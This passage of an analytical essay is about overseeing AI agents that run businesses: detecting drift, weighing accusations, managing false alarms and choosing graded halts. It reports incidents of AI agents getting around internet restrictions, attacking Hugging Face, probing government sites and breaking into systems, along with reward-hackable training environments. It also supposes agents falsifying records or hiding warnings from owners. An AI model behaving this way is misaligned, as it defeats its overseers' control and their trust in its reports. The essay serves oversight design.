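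With AI agents, the owners could also run a test that would be difficult with human managers, which is to redo the annual plan with the growth limit removed from the agents' files. If the agents then planned for 55% growth instead of 50%, the owners would know that the limit was lowering planned growth by five percentage points and could decide whether to accept the inspection. The test wouldn't show whether the agents were loyal, since drifted agents might respond to the limit in the same way.

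## False accusations of drift by rivals and opponents

A company's opponents can exploit the signs of drift to accuse it falsely. Senator Church apparently meant it when he suggested that the CIA might be a rogue elephant, but a competitor may accuse a company of drift without believing it. Suppose a rival reseller falsely tells the parts company's customers that the company's AI agents have escaped their owners' control. The rival can still truthfully cite the company's fast growth, heavy reinvestment, opaque decisions and few vetoes as evidence.

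Drift is an attractive accusation for a rival to make because it can frighten customers and lenders, who may doubt that a company nobody controls will honour its contracts. It is also hard to disprove, partly because the rival doesn't have to say what is missing, as someone alleging theft would. In the earlier example, a stock count that agreed with the agents' reports lowered the probability of drift only from 6% to 3%. The rival doesn't need to invent evidence either, since successful AI-run companies tend to show the same four signs as drifting ones.

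### Pseudonymous attacks on listed companies

The stock market offers the best data on accusations by people who may profit from them. A short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less, and so gains when bad news lowers the price. Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, studied articles that recommended betting against companies worth at least $2 billion, published from 2010 to 2017 on Seeking Alpha, a website for investors. He counted an author as pseudonymous only if three hired workers all agreed that the author's profile didn't identify a real person. He compared 1,720 pseudonymous articles with signed articles about similar companies.

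Two days after a pseudonymous article, the company's share price was on average about 1.1% lower than wider market movements would predict. By the fifth day, the gap had narrowed to 0.7%. Prices did not recover in this way after signed articles. On the day a pseudonymous article was published, demand rose for put options (bets on a fall) relative to call options (bets on a rise). This pattern reversed as prices recovered. Mitts thinks that pseudonymous authors probably made many of these trades, but he acknowledges that he can't prove it.

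He estimated the mispricing at $20.1 billion. People who sold in the five trading days starting on the day of publication would have received that much more at the price after those days. The estimate treats the later price as correct, so unrelated good news in that week would count as mispricing. Most of the fall in prices also lasted, so the study doesn't show that most of the articles were wrong.

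Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, published a rebuttal, *Distorting the Shorts* (Block 2022). He found that only 359 of the 1,720 articles (20.9%) disclosed that the author was betting against the company. Another 338 had no recorded disclosure either way. Prices did not rebound after the articles by disclosed short sellers. He attributed the rebound in the full sample to articles published within ten days of an earnings announcement, when prices and options trading are often volatile anyway. The rebound also disappeared when he included companies worth between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, which Mitts had excluded because smaller companies' prices respond more slowly to news.

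Block also says that $20.1 billion is only 0.02% of the companies' combined market value. That comparison makes the losses look too small, because it counts a company's whole value once for each article about it (Apple appears 35 times), while Mitts counted only shares that changed hands.

The two also disagree about Mitts's main example, an article by an author called SkyTides about Insulet, a maker of insulin pumps. Insulet's shares fell 7% and recovered within days. SkyTides gave Block a tax record showing a profit of $1,369.91 on Insulet options, from trades made before an earlier article. Block adds that shares in ten similar companies fell at the same time. By his figures, though, those shares fell about 5% on average and regained less than half of that, while Insulet's regained almost all of their loss.

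Most of the articles may not have accused anyone of misconduct. Block looked up authors Mitts had listed as examples and found that they mostly argued that a share was too expensive. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (2026) studied funds that campaign publicly against companies and found no evidence of manipulative communication. Together, the studies suggest that manipulation is more likely when an accuser has no reputation to lose, but they don't measure how many accusations are false.

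### The Wirecard case

Discounting accusations from people who profit from them can be a costly mistake. In early 2019 the Financial Times reported that Asian offices of Wirecard, a German payments company, were inflating profits by moving cash among themselves. Wirecard denied knowing of this, and an independent audit cleared it of criminal liability, according to the German broadcaster DW. The shares lost 40% of their value in under three weeks.

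On 18 February, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months, its first such ban on a single company's shares. BaFin said that volatility and the growth in short positions had created uncertainty about the right price (Associated Press, 2019). Wirecard accused the newspaper of helping short sellers profit.

In April, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two Financial Times journalists. Almost two months earlier, a surveillance unit at the Frankfurt exchange had reviewed more than half of the trading and found no clear evidence of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg's *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021). BaFin had access to more trading data than the exchange did, but Bloomberg could not establish why BaFin filed the complaint anyway.

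Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing. That September, German prosecutors closed their investigation of journalists who had reported on the company. MarketBeat's *German prosecutors drop probe of journalists over Wirecard* (2020) reports that the prosecutors called the reporting "fundamentally accurate" and had found no evidence of concrete contacts between the journalists and short sellers.

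Short sellers stood to gain from Wirecard's fall, and they were right to bet on it. A rule of ignoring anyone with a financial interest would have excluded them. Suspicion of the short sellers also spread to journalists who had no proven link to them. Asking Wirecard's banks directly to confirm the cash could have tested the company's accounts, whatever the critics' motives were.

### Accusations against AI developers

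A limited search of news reports up to early December 2026 found no case in which a competitor of an AI developer or AI-run business, or a government in dispute with one, publicly accused it of losing control and was later proved wrong, though such cases may exist. The closest case found was a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which was about whether the government could trust Anthropic rather than whether Anthropic had lost control of its model.

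The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation stopped military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The government argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to its models and that officials couldn't trust the company to protect the models' integrity. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its public statements.

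In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic as unlawful retaliation. She found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also noted that the defense secretary had proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology days before the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology that Anthropic could have corrected if the government had let it respond, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

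In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. As ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does and not on why. It also had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

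*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that a think tank aligned with President Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI to support the Pentagon. Developers may publish fewer warnings if they expect opponents to use them this way.

Hugging Face's claim that AI agents had attacked it was true, as OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Hugging Face's chief executive called on OpenAI to provide $100 million in computing resources for the Hugging Face community's cyber defences, so his company had something to gain. But he also asked for complete records that independent researchers could examine (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*).

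The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Escapes Human Control Just Like We Feared* reported that Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, responded to the attack only with "Troubling …". In August he accused OpenAI's leaders of stealing a non-profit. He had earlier sued them over OpenAI and lost. His accusation resembles one of drift because it alleges that an organization abandoned its purpose, but it concerns human executives.

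### Weighing an accusation

The likelihood ratio of an accusation is the rate at which the accuser would accuse drifted companies divided by the rate at which it would accuse loyal ones. Suppose a rival reseller would accuse 90% of drifted competitors and 60% of loyal ones. The ratio is 1.5, so the accusation raises the probability of drift from 1% to only 1.5%. A customer with nothing to gain might accuse 30% of drifted suppliers and 1% of loyal ones. That ratio is 30, so the customer's accusation raises the probability from 1% to 23%.

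An accuser's motive matters because it affects how often they would make a false claim. Their conduct matters too. A rival that calls the parts company uncontrollable while trying to buy it probably doesn't believe its own accusation. If the rival only repeats growth and veto figures that the owners have already considered, the accusation gives them almost no new evidence.

Evidence that others can check is equally strong whoever supplies it. If the rival says that the parts company's warehouse is half empty, the owners can have someone count the stock. With the likelihood ratio from the earlier example, a count that found stock missing would raise the probability of drift from 1.5% to 43%, compared with 34% if nobody had made an accusation. Markopolos worked for a firm with a product similar to Madoff's, but anyone could look up the size of the options market. Mitts and Block also both had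 financial interests in their argument. Mitts had consulted for companies that short sellers targeted (until April 2020, by his account), but he published his data, so readers can check the effect of earnings dates without trusting either man.

An accuser can mislead people with true evidence by leaving out the evidence that favors the company. Suppose a loyal company has a 1% chance of a counting error in each of 40 product lines. A rival that checked them all would find at least one error about a third of the time, and could report it without mentioning the lines without errors. The owners should therefore count some randomly chosen lines as well as the one the rival names.

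### Costs for false claims

If false accusations cost the accuser something, those that remain are better evidence. Suppose a fine for knowingly false claims leads rivals to accuse 6% of loyal competitors instead of 60%. Some rivals with true suspicions also stay silent because they fear they couldn't prove them, so the share of drifted competitors accused falls from 90% to 60%. Among 1,000 companies, 10 of which have drifted:

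| | True accusations | False accusations | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 9 | 594 | 1.5% |
| Fine for knowingly false claims | 6 | 59 | 9% |

The fine makes an accusation about six times as likely to be true, but it also deters a third of the true accusations. Whether the fine is worthwhile depends on how easily overseers could find another way to identify the three drifted companies that are no longer accused.

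The penalty for making an accusation should depend on whether the accuser lied, not on whether the accusation was unwelcome. The Financial Times journalists spent more than a year under investigation for accurate reporting. People who bet against the retailer GameStop in 2021 faced threats of violence and had to testify before Congress, according to *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds*. Consequences like these deter true accusations as well as false ones.

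Pseudonyms help liars avoid damage to their reputation. Mitts explains this with a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, in which listeners judge an author by past accuracy. For example, suppose half of all new authors are honest and right 90% of the time, while the others make claims at random and are right half the time. After one wrong claim, the probability that an author is honest falls from 50% to 17%, and after two it falls to 4%. If the author starts again under a new name, the probability returns to 50%.

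Banning pseudonyms would also silence honest people who fear lawsuits or their employers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Short and Distort* (2018) proposes instead that regulators hold websites accountable for tolerating manipulation. The sites control the accounts, so they can punish repeat offenders without ending pseudonymity. A regulator that collects warnings about AI-run companies could similarly verify each accuser's identity but keep it secret. This would let employees report problems safely and stop a rival from submitting the same false claim under several names.

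### Accusations in bulk

AI makes it easy to produce many accusations in different styles. If ten rivals independently accused the parts company and each accusation had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability of drift would rise from 1% to 37%. If one rival wrote all ten, they would count as one accusation, and the probability would rise only to 1.5%. Mitts reports that authors who switch pseudonyms leave detectable traces of their writing style, but a language model that rewrote each article might remove those traces.

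Overseers should therefore count distinct claims they can check rather than messages. Investigating 500 accusations against the parts company at $2,000 each would cost the regulator $1 million, but if they contain only three different factual claims, checking those would cost $6,000. Vague accusations can wait, although this may delay reports from honest employees who sense a problem without knowing the details. The regulator could ask these employees what they have seen.

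### Warnings dismissed as attacks

False accusations give a drifted organization an excuse to ignore true ones. Lamont (2012), in *Go Down Fighting*, studied companies that fought short sellers with lawsuits, investigations and attempts to make their shares harder to borrow. The study covered 326 incidents at some 270 companies, according to Investment Executive's *If short sellers take heat, maybe it's time to bail out*. In the year after a company took such action, its shares did worse than expected by about 2% a month.

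These results suggest that critics were often right about the share price, but they don't necessarily suggest that the companies had done anything wrong. Lamont attributes the results to obstacles to short selling, which allow shares to become overpriced. A loyal company may also sue a rival that is lying about it, so a hostile response to critics is weak evidence of drift.

The owners of the parts company can learn more from whether the agents address the factual claims in an accusation. If the rival says that the warehouse is half empty, loyal agents may call the rival dishonest but should still let someone count the stock. Agents that refuse the count because the rival is biased have given no reason to think the warehouse is full. The owners should also receive accusations directly, because agents that sort the company's mail could label an accurate warning as spam.

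## What false alarms cost and how graded responses reduce the cost

When an indicator or a rival raises a warning, the owners have to decide how strongly to respond. Stopping the parts company for a month would cost about $3.3 million in sales. If the company was loyal, the owners would lose those sales for nothing, garages would wait for brake pads, and some would switch to another reseller for good.

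Owners also pay for investigators' time to check flags, or taxpayers do if the investigators work for a regulator. In the example where 8 of 107 flags were right, investigating all 107 at $100,000 each would cost $10.7 million, or about $1.3 million for each organization that had drifted. Companies that hold back growth to avoid a flag lose money even if nobody investigates them.

False alarms also cause harm later, to people who had nothing to do with the original alarm. Overseers may take the next warning less seriously or adjust the indicator so that it stops raising warnings of that kind.

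### Whether people stop believing warnings

The best evidence on ignored warnings comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used differences in false-alarm rates across the United States to explain how many people tornadoes killed and injured. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that a tornado is more likely to kill people in an area with an above-average false-alarm rate.

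*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether residents said they took protective action, and residents' estimates of that share were unrelated to the real one. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they took shelter.

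One study relies on people's reports of what they do in a storm, which may be inaccurate, and the other on deaths and injuries, which also depend on housing, the time of day and how hard the local storms are to forecast. A regression can only partly adjust for those factors. Residents also probably can't respond to a false-alarm rate they don't know. An owner who receives every flag and learns how each one turned out would know the rate much better, so the effect could be stronger among overseers than among the public, but this is a guess that neither study tested.

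Warnings take up people's time even when people believe them. According to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* reports that people spent an average of 234 million hours a year under warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year. Those warnings covered whole counties. The National Weather Service now draws them around the storm's expected path, so a false alarm disturbs fewer people.

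Forecasters can also issue fewer warnings. Simmons told the newspaper that they had recently raised their warning threshold without becoming more skilled, so they issued fewer false alarms but missed more storms and gave people less time to take cover.

### Detectors that stay weakened

Security teams often respond to false alarms by narrowing the rule that raised them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that search computer records for signs of an attack. One rule raises an alarm when someone deletes important scheduled tasks, including those of the Windows Defender antivirus program. Defender deletes and recreates its own tasks whenever it upgrades, so in 2022 a maintainer added an exception, called an exclusion, for deletions by machine accounts.

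Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later, and most removals happened within six months. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U suggest that people review a rule when it raises an alarm, so an exclusion removes the signal that would make someone reconsider it.

Maintainers didn't seem to prioritize the riskiest exclusions. An exclusion lasted about as long whether its rule was the only one in the collection for a given attack technique or one of several. An attacker without special privileges could exploit 64% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location just by choosing the right file name.

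Lasting exclusions are not necessarily mistakes, since the innocent activity may also continue for years. The results come from one public collection, and a company that maintains rules for its own computers may behave differently. The researchers used a program to identify exclusions, and one of them checked a sample of its findings by hand and agreed with about 83%.

The owners of the parts company could make the same mistake. Suppose a popular brake pad triggers a false alarm for growth, and the owners exclude brake pads from the indicator. A year later the agents could overbuy brake pads without triggering an alarm, or record other purchases as brake pads. The owners should give each exclusion an expiry date, perhaps six months away, and include brake pads in random stock counts in the meantime.

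### The threshold for a halt

Suppose that the only choices are to halt a flagged organization or leave it alone. Let p be the probability that it has drifted, C the cost of halting a loyal organization, and L the loss that halting a drifted one would avert, after subtracting the cost of that halt. A halt wastes (1 − p) × C on average and saves p × L. It is worthwhile when the saving is larger, which happens when:

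p > C / (C + L)

If a wrongful halt costs $10 million and a justified one averts a loss of $200 million, the threshold is 10/210, or 4.8%. A flag that is right 7.5% of the time would justify a halt, even though more than nine in ten halts would be mistakes. These amounts suit a larger business than the parts company, but the threshold depends only on their ratio. It would also be 4.8% if a wrongful halt cost $500,000 and a justified one averted a loss of $10 million.

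Whoever decides may not bear all of these costs. If $150 million of the $200 million loss would fall on customers, owners who considered only their own $50 million would use a threshold of 10/60, or 17%, and would leave the organization running. A regulator has the opposite incentive if the public blames it for missed cases but the company pays for wrongful halts.

### Auditing before halting

Overseers can usually investigate before they halt anything. Suppose an audit costs $100,000, catches 90% of drifted organizations and wrongly fails 5% of loyal ones, and that the overseers halt only organizations that fail:

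| Response to a flag | Cost if the organization has drifted | Cost if it is loyal | Expected cost when 7.5% of flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $200 million | $0 | $15 million |
| Halt at once | $0 | $10 million | $9.25 million |
| Audit, then halt on failure | $20.1 million | $0.6 million | $2.06 million |

The $20.1 million is the price of the audit plus a 10% chance of losing $200 million because the audit missed the drift. The $0.6 million is the price of the audit plus a 5% chance of a wrongful halt.

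The audit is valuable because its result can change the decision. An organization that fails has a 59% probability of having drifted, far above the 4.8% threshold, while one that passes has a probability of about 0.8%. If the overseers would halt the organization even after it passed, they would be wasting the $100,000.

With these figures, auditing first is the cheapest response when the probability of drift is between about 0.3% and 32%. The base rate therefore affects which response is cheapest. At a base rate of 10%, the same flag is right 47% of the time, and halting at once costs $5.3 million on average, compared with $9.8 million for auditing first.

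When 7.5% of flags are right, the audit must also catch at least 42% of drifted organizations to result in smaller losses than an immediate halt. Auditors may not know how many they miss. After its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

A drifted organization can also keep doing harm while the auditors work. Auditing first is $7.19 million cheaper than halting, and the audit catches drift in 6.75% of flagged organizations (90% of 7.5%). The delay would cancel that saving if it added 7.19/0.0675, or about $106 million, to the loss in each of those cases. If the $200 million loss builds up evenly over two years, a month's delay adds only about $8 million. If the agents could transfer all the money in a day, a month-long audit would end too late to prevent the loss.

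Overseers could also restrict the organization while they audit it. If suspending large purchases costs $300,000 per organization and prevents the extra damage, the expected cost rises from $2.06 million to only $2.36 million.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed a general scheme of graded enforcement in *Responsive Regulation*. They drew it as a pyramid because regulators should use the mild measures at its base most often. In their example, a regulator starts with persuasion and moves up only if the company doesn't comply:

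1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil penalty
4. a criminal penalty
5. suspension of the company's licence
6. permanent loss of the licence

The regulator returns to milder measures when the company starts to cooperate. Persuasion takes little effort, and many companies will correct a problem once it is pointed out. But Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works best when the company knows that harsher measures are available. A regulator whose only power is to close a company may never use that power for ordinary violations, so the company has little reason to fear it.

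The pyramid fits drift imperfectly because each step depends on whether the company cooperates. A loyal company may dispute a false flag, and a drifted one may comply politely but continue as before. Overseers looking for drift should escalate when the evidence gets stronger, and treat a lack of cooperation as evidence only when it blocks a reasonable check.

### Prompt corrective action for banks

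American bank regulators have used steps based on measurements since 1992. Congress created the scheme, called prompt corrective action, after regulators had let many failing savings institutions stay open too long. It relies mainly on capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. One of its measures is capital as a percentage of assets, with riskier assets counting for more:

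| Category | Total capital ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | No additional limits |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% to 10% | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Pressure to raise capital, merge or replace managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | A separate test: tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Normally a receiver within 90 days |

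(Banks must meet other capital ratios too.)

A false alarm at 7.9% does fairly little harm under this scheme, because a sound bank has to write a plan and slow its growth but can stay open. The scheme also limits regulators' freedom to wait, because once a bank reaches the last category, they normally have to close it or justify another course.

The scheme performed poorly in the financial crisis that began in 2007. GAO reported in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that every bank that went through the scheme for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had not gone through it. Capital often falls only after other signs of trouble, because a bank may not record the loss on a bad loan until long after making the loan. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional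 triggers. Most of the regulators and others it consulted still thought the scheme helped by encouraging banks to raise capital and making closures more orderly.

The banks that failed are the hardest cases, and GAO's comparison doesn't show how many others recovered because of early restrictions. Still, steps that depend on a late sign will come late, however carefully designed. At the parts company, a fall in operating cash flow would be a late sign, since the agents could buy unsaleable stock for months before the fall showed.

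### Wald's sequential test

A graded scheme also needs a rule for how much evidence to collect before taking the next step. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies. The inspector updates the likelihood ratio after each item and stops when the ratio is high or low enough, so the number of items isn't fixed in advance.

Suppose an outsider counts the parts company's stock one product line at a time, in random order. The count contradicts the agents' records for 20% of lines at a drifted company and 2% at a loyal one. Each mismatch multiplies the likelihood ratio for drift by 10 (20%/2%), and each match multiplies it by about 0.82 (80%/98%).

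The owners want to fail at most about 5% of loyal companies and miss at most about 10% of drifted ones, as in the audit above. Wald's approximate limits are then:

- Fail the company if the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18.
- Clear it if the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.
- Otherwise, count another line.

Twelve correct lines in a row bring the ratio below 0.105 and clear the company. One error isn't enough to fail it, but two errors in the first five lines are, because they give a ratio of about 54. A fixed test with about the same error rates would require 18 lines and fail the company after two errors. The sequential test therefore saves six counts for the 78% of loyal companies that would get through the first 12 lines without an error.

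The calculation assumes that errors at a loyal company are independent. A broken scanner could cause several at once, so the owners should find out why a line was wrong before treating the next error as new evidence. They also shouldn't simply repeat an ordinary test every month, because a test that wrongly fails 5% of loyal companies each time would fail 46% of them at least once in a year if the results were independent.

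### A ladder for the parts company

The owners could combine these ideas. They would take steps according to the evidence, as in the banking scheme, and use checks like the sequential count to decide when to move:

| Step | What the owners do | Evidence needed to climb to it | Evidence needed to come down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine checks | Sample decisions, plant bad proposals and count random stock lines | None | None |
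| 2. Questions | Ask for an explanation and get statements directly from the bank | One flag, such as growth above its limit | The payments are real and the explanation fits the size of the market |
| 3. Audit | Hire an outsider to count stock and contact customers | An important claim that the owners can't confirm | The company passes the count and customers confirm their orders |
| 4. Tighter limits | Approve every new supplier and every purchase above $5,000 | A failed count | The owners find the cause, fix it, and get a clean result from a new count |
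| 5. Partial halt | Let the agents fill existing orders but buy nothing | Payments outside the agents' authority, or buying after an order to stop | Investigators explain the breach, and the agents respect the limit in repeated tests |
| 6. Full halt | Shut the agents down and let people run the company | Deliberately falsified records, or attempts to get around the partial halt | Replacement agents pass tests and start at step 4 |

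The owners can skip steps. If they discover that agents have falsified bank records, they should go directly to the full halt. A growth flag alone, with a 7.5% probability of drift, takes them only to step 2.

Having milder steps available raises the probability of drift needed to justify harsher ones. Suppose tighter limits cost a loyal parts company $50,000 and avert $4 million of a $10 million loss from drift, while a full halt costs $500,000 and averts the whole loss. Moving from limits to a halt adds $450,000 in cost if the company is loyal and averts another $6 million if it has drifted. The move is therefore justified when the probability of drift exceeds 0.45/6.45, or 7%, compared with 4.8% if the owners could only choose between a full halt and nothing.

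Tighter limits work only if the owners read what they approve, which they can check by planting a few bad requests.

Every step above the first should also have an end date, such as 30 days, when the owners must move up, move down or record why they are staying. Otherwise a loyal company could remain under expensive limits for years after a false alarm, just as outdated exclusions can remain in detection rules. Time without a new flag isn't enough reason to move down, because a company that can't buy anything has little opportunity to misbehave.

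### Partial pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took graded measures against misbehaviour by their own models. They mostly paused training and testing rather than a company's operations, but they had to make similar decisions about what to stop and when to resume.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that, in a small internal trial, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed, so the company paused access. Before restoring it, OpenAI reran some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, however, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing resources. Rerunning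 known failures also can't show how well the safeguards would catch new ones.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that it then examined each piece of work separately to decide whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. That pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements,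 while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

OpenAI also changed how it handles uncertain flags. If its monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the flag is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes sense when a short pause would do far less harm than a breach. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and wrote that the wider security changes had caused "great cost and delays".

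The procedure soon failed to work as planned. In September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. The run didn't stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI then took the larger step of pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

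OpenAI resumed frontier model training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and that OpenAI fixed these. A deliberate attempt to escape is better evidence for relaxing a response than 11 days without an incident would have been. But the account is OpenAI's own. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two groups had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those weaknesses.

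Anthropic's pauses were also partial. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. An environment is a practice task with a way of scoring the model's work. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated those only after someone had fixed them.

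During the summer, after the break-ins by its models, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It resumed most reinforcement learning once it had built a program to detect escape attempts, but kept some environments paused until a person could review them.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A company that worries only about false alarms can easily make this mistake, because a wrongly dismissed flag looks like a false positive in its records.

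These pauses followed real incidents, so they provide little evidence of how much a graded response saves when the alarm is false. Neither company has published enough figures to compare the disruption its pauses caused with the harm they prevented. The monitoring OpenAI planned for users of its Astra model is closer to a test of false alarms. OpenAI warned that this monitoring would sometimes flag legitimate work. A ChatGPT user may then be able to review the action and continue, while a task that runs through OpenAI's API stops. A false positive could therefore delay a ChatGPT user by only a minute but make an API user lose the whole task.

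### Objections to acting in steps

The early steps of a graded response can warn an organization that has drifted. If the owners of the parts company ask about missing stock before they count it, the agents could correct the records or order replacements first. In the audit calculation, if a warning lowered the catch rate from 90% to below 42%, halting immediately would be cheaper than auditing first.

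The owners can reduce this risk by starting with checks that the agents don't see or that happen anyway, such as reviewing bank statements and doing random stock counts. They can also copy the logs before asking questions. But agents may still learn from each check. When Anthropic added its new detector to training, it modified the program to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the detector.

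Small steps can also replace decisive ones. Requesting another report is easier than closing a business, and an overseer who has requested five may feel that he has acted. Competitors can also create pressure to resume. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period. The article adds that nothing guarantees they will, partly because of market pressure.

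Deadlines help, especially if the response becomes stricter unless somebody produces evidence against it, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule. The delay in September shows that such a rule also needs a working stop mechanism and a person who knows they are responsible for using it. The owners could test both by staging a false alarm and measuring how long a partial halt takes.

Some harms happen too quickly for the owners to investigate before acting. An agent can send the company's cash abroad in seconds, and investigators may never recover it. The owners should block actions like this first and investigate afterward. Holding a large payment for an hour does a loyal company very little harm. Anthropic's detector for its internal security tests similarly blocks a suspected escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

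Larger irreversible harms can make flags almost irrelevant. If a wrongful halt costs $10 million and drift could cause a loss of $10 billion, a halt is justified once the probability of drift exceeds 0.1%. A base rate of 1% would then justify halting every such organization before anyone raised a flag. In that case it would be better not to give the agents the power to cause the loss, or to require a person's approval each time they use it.
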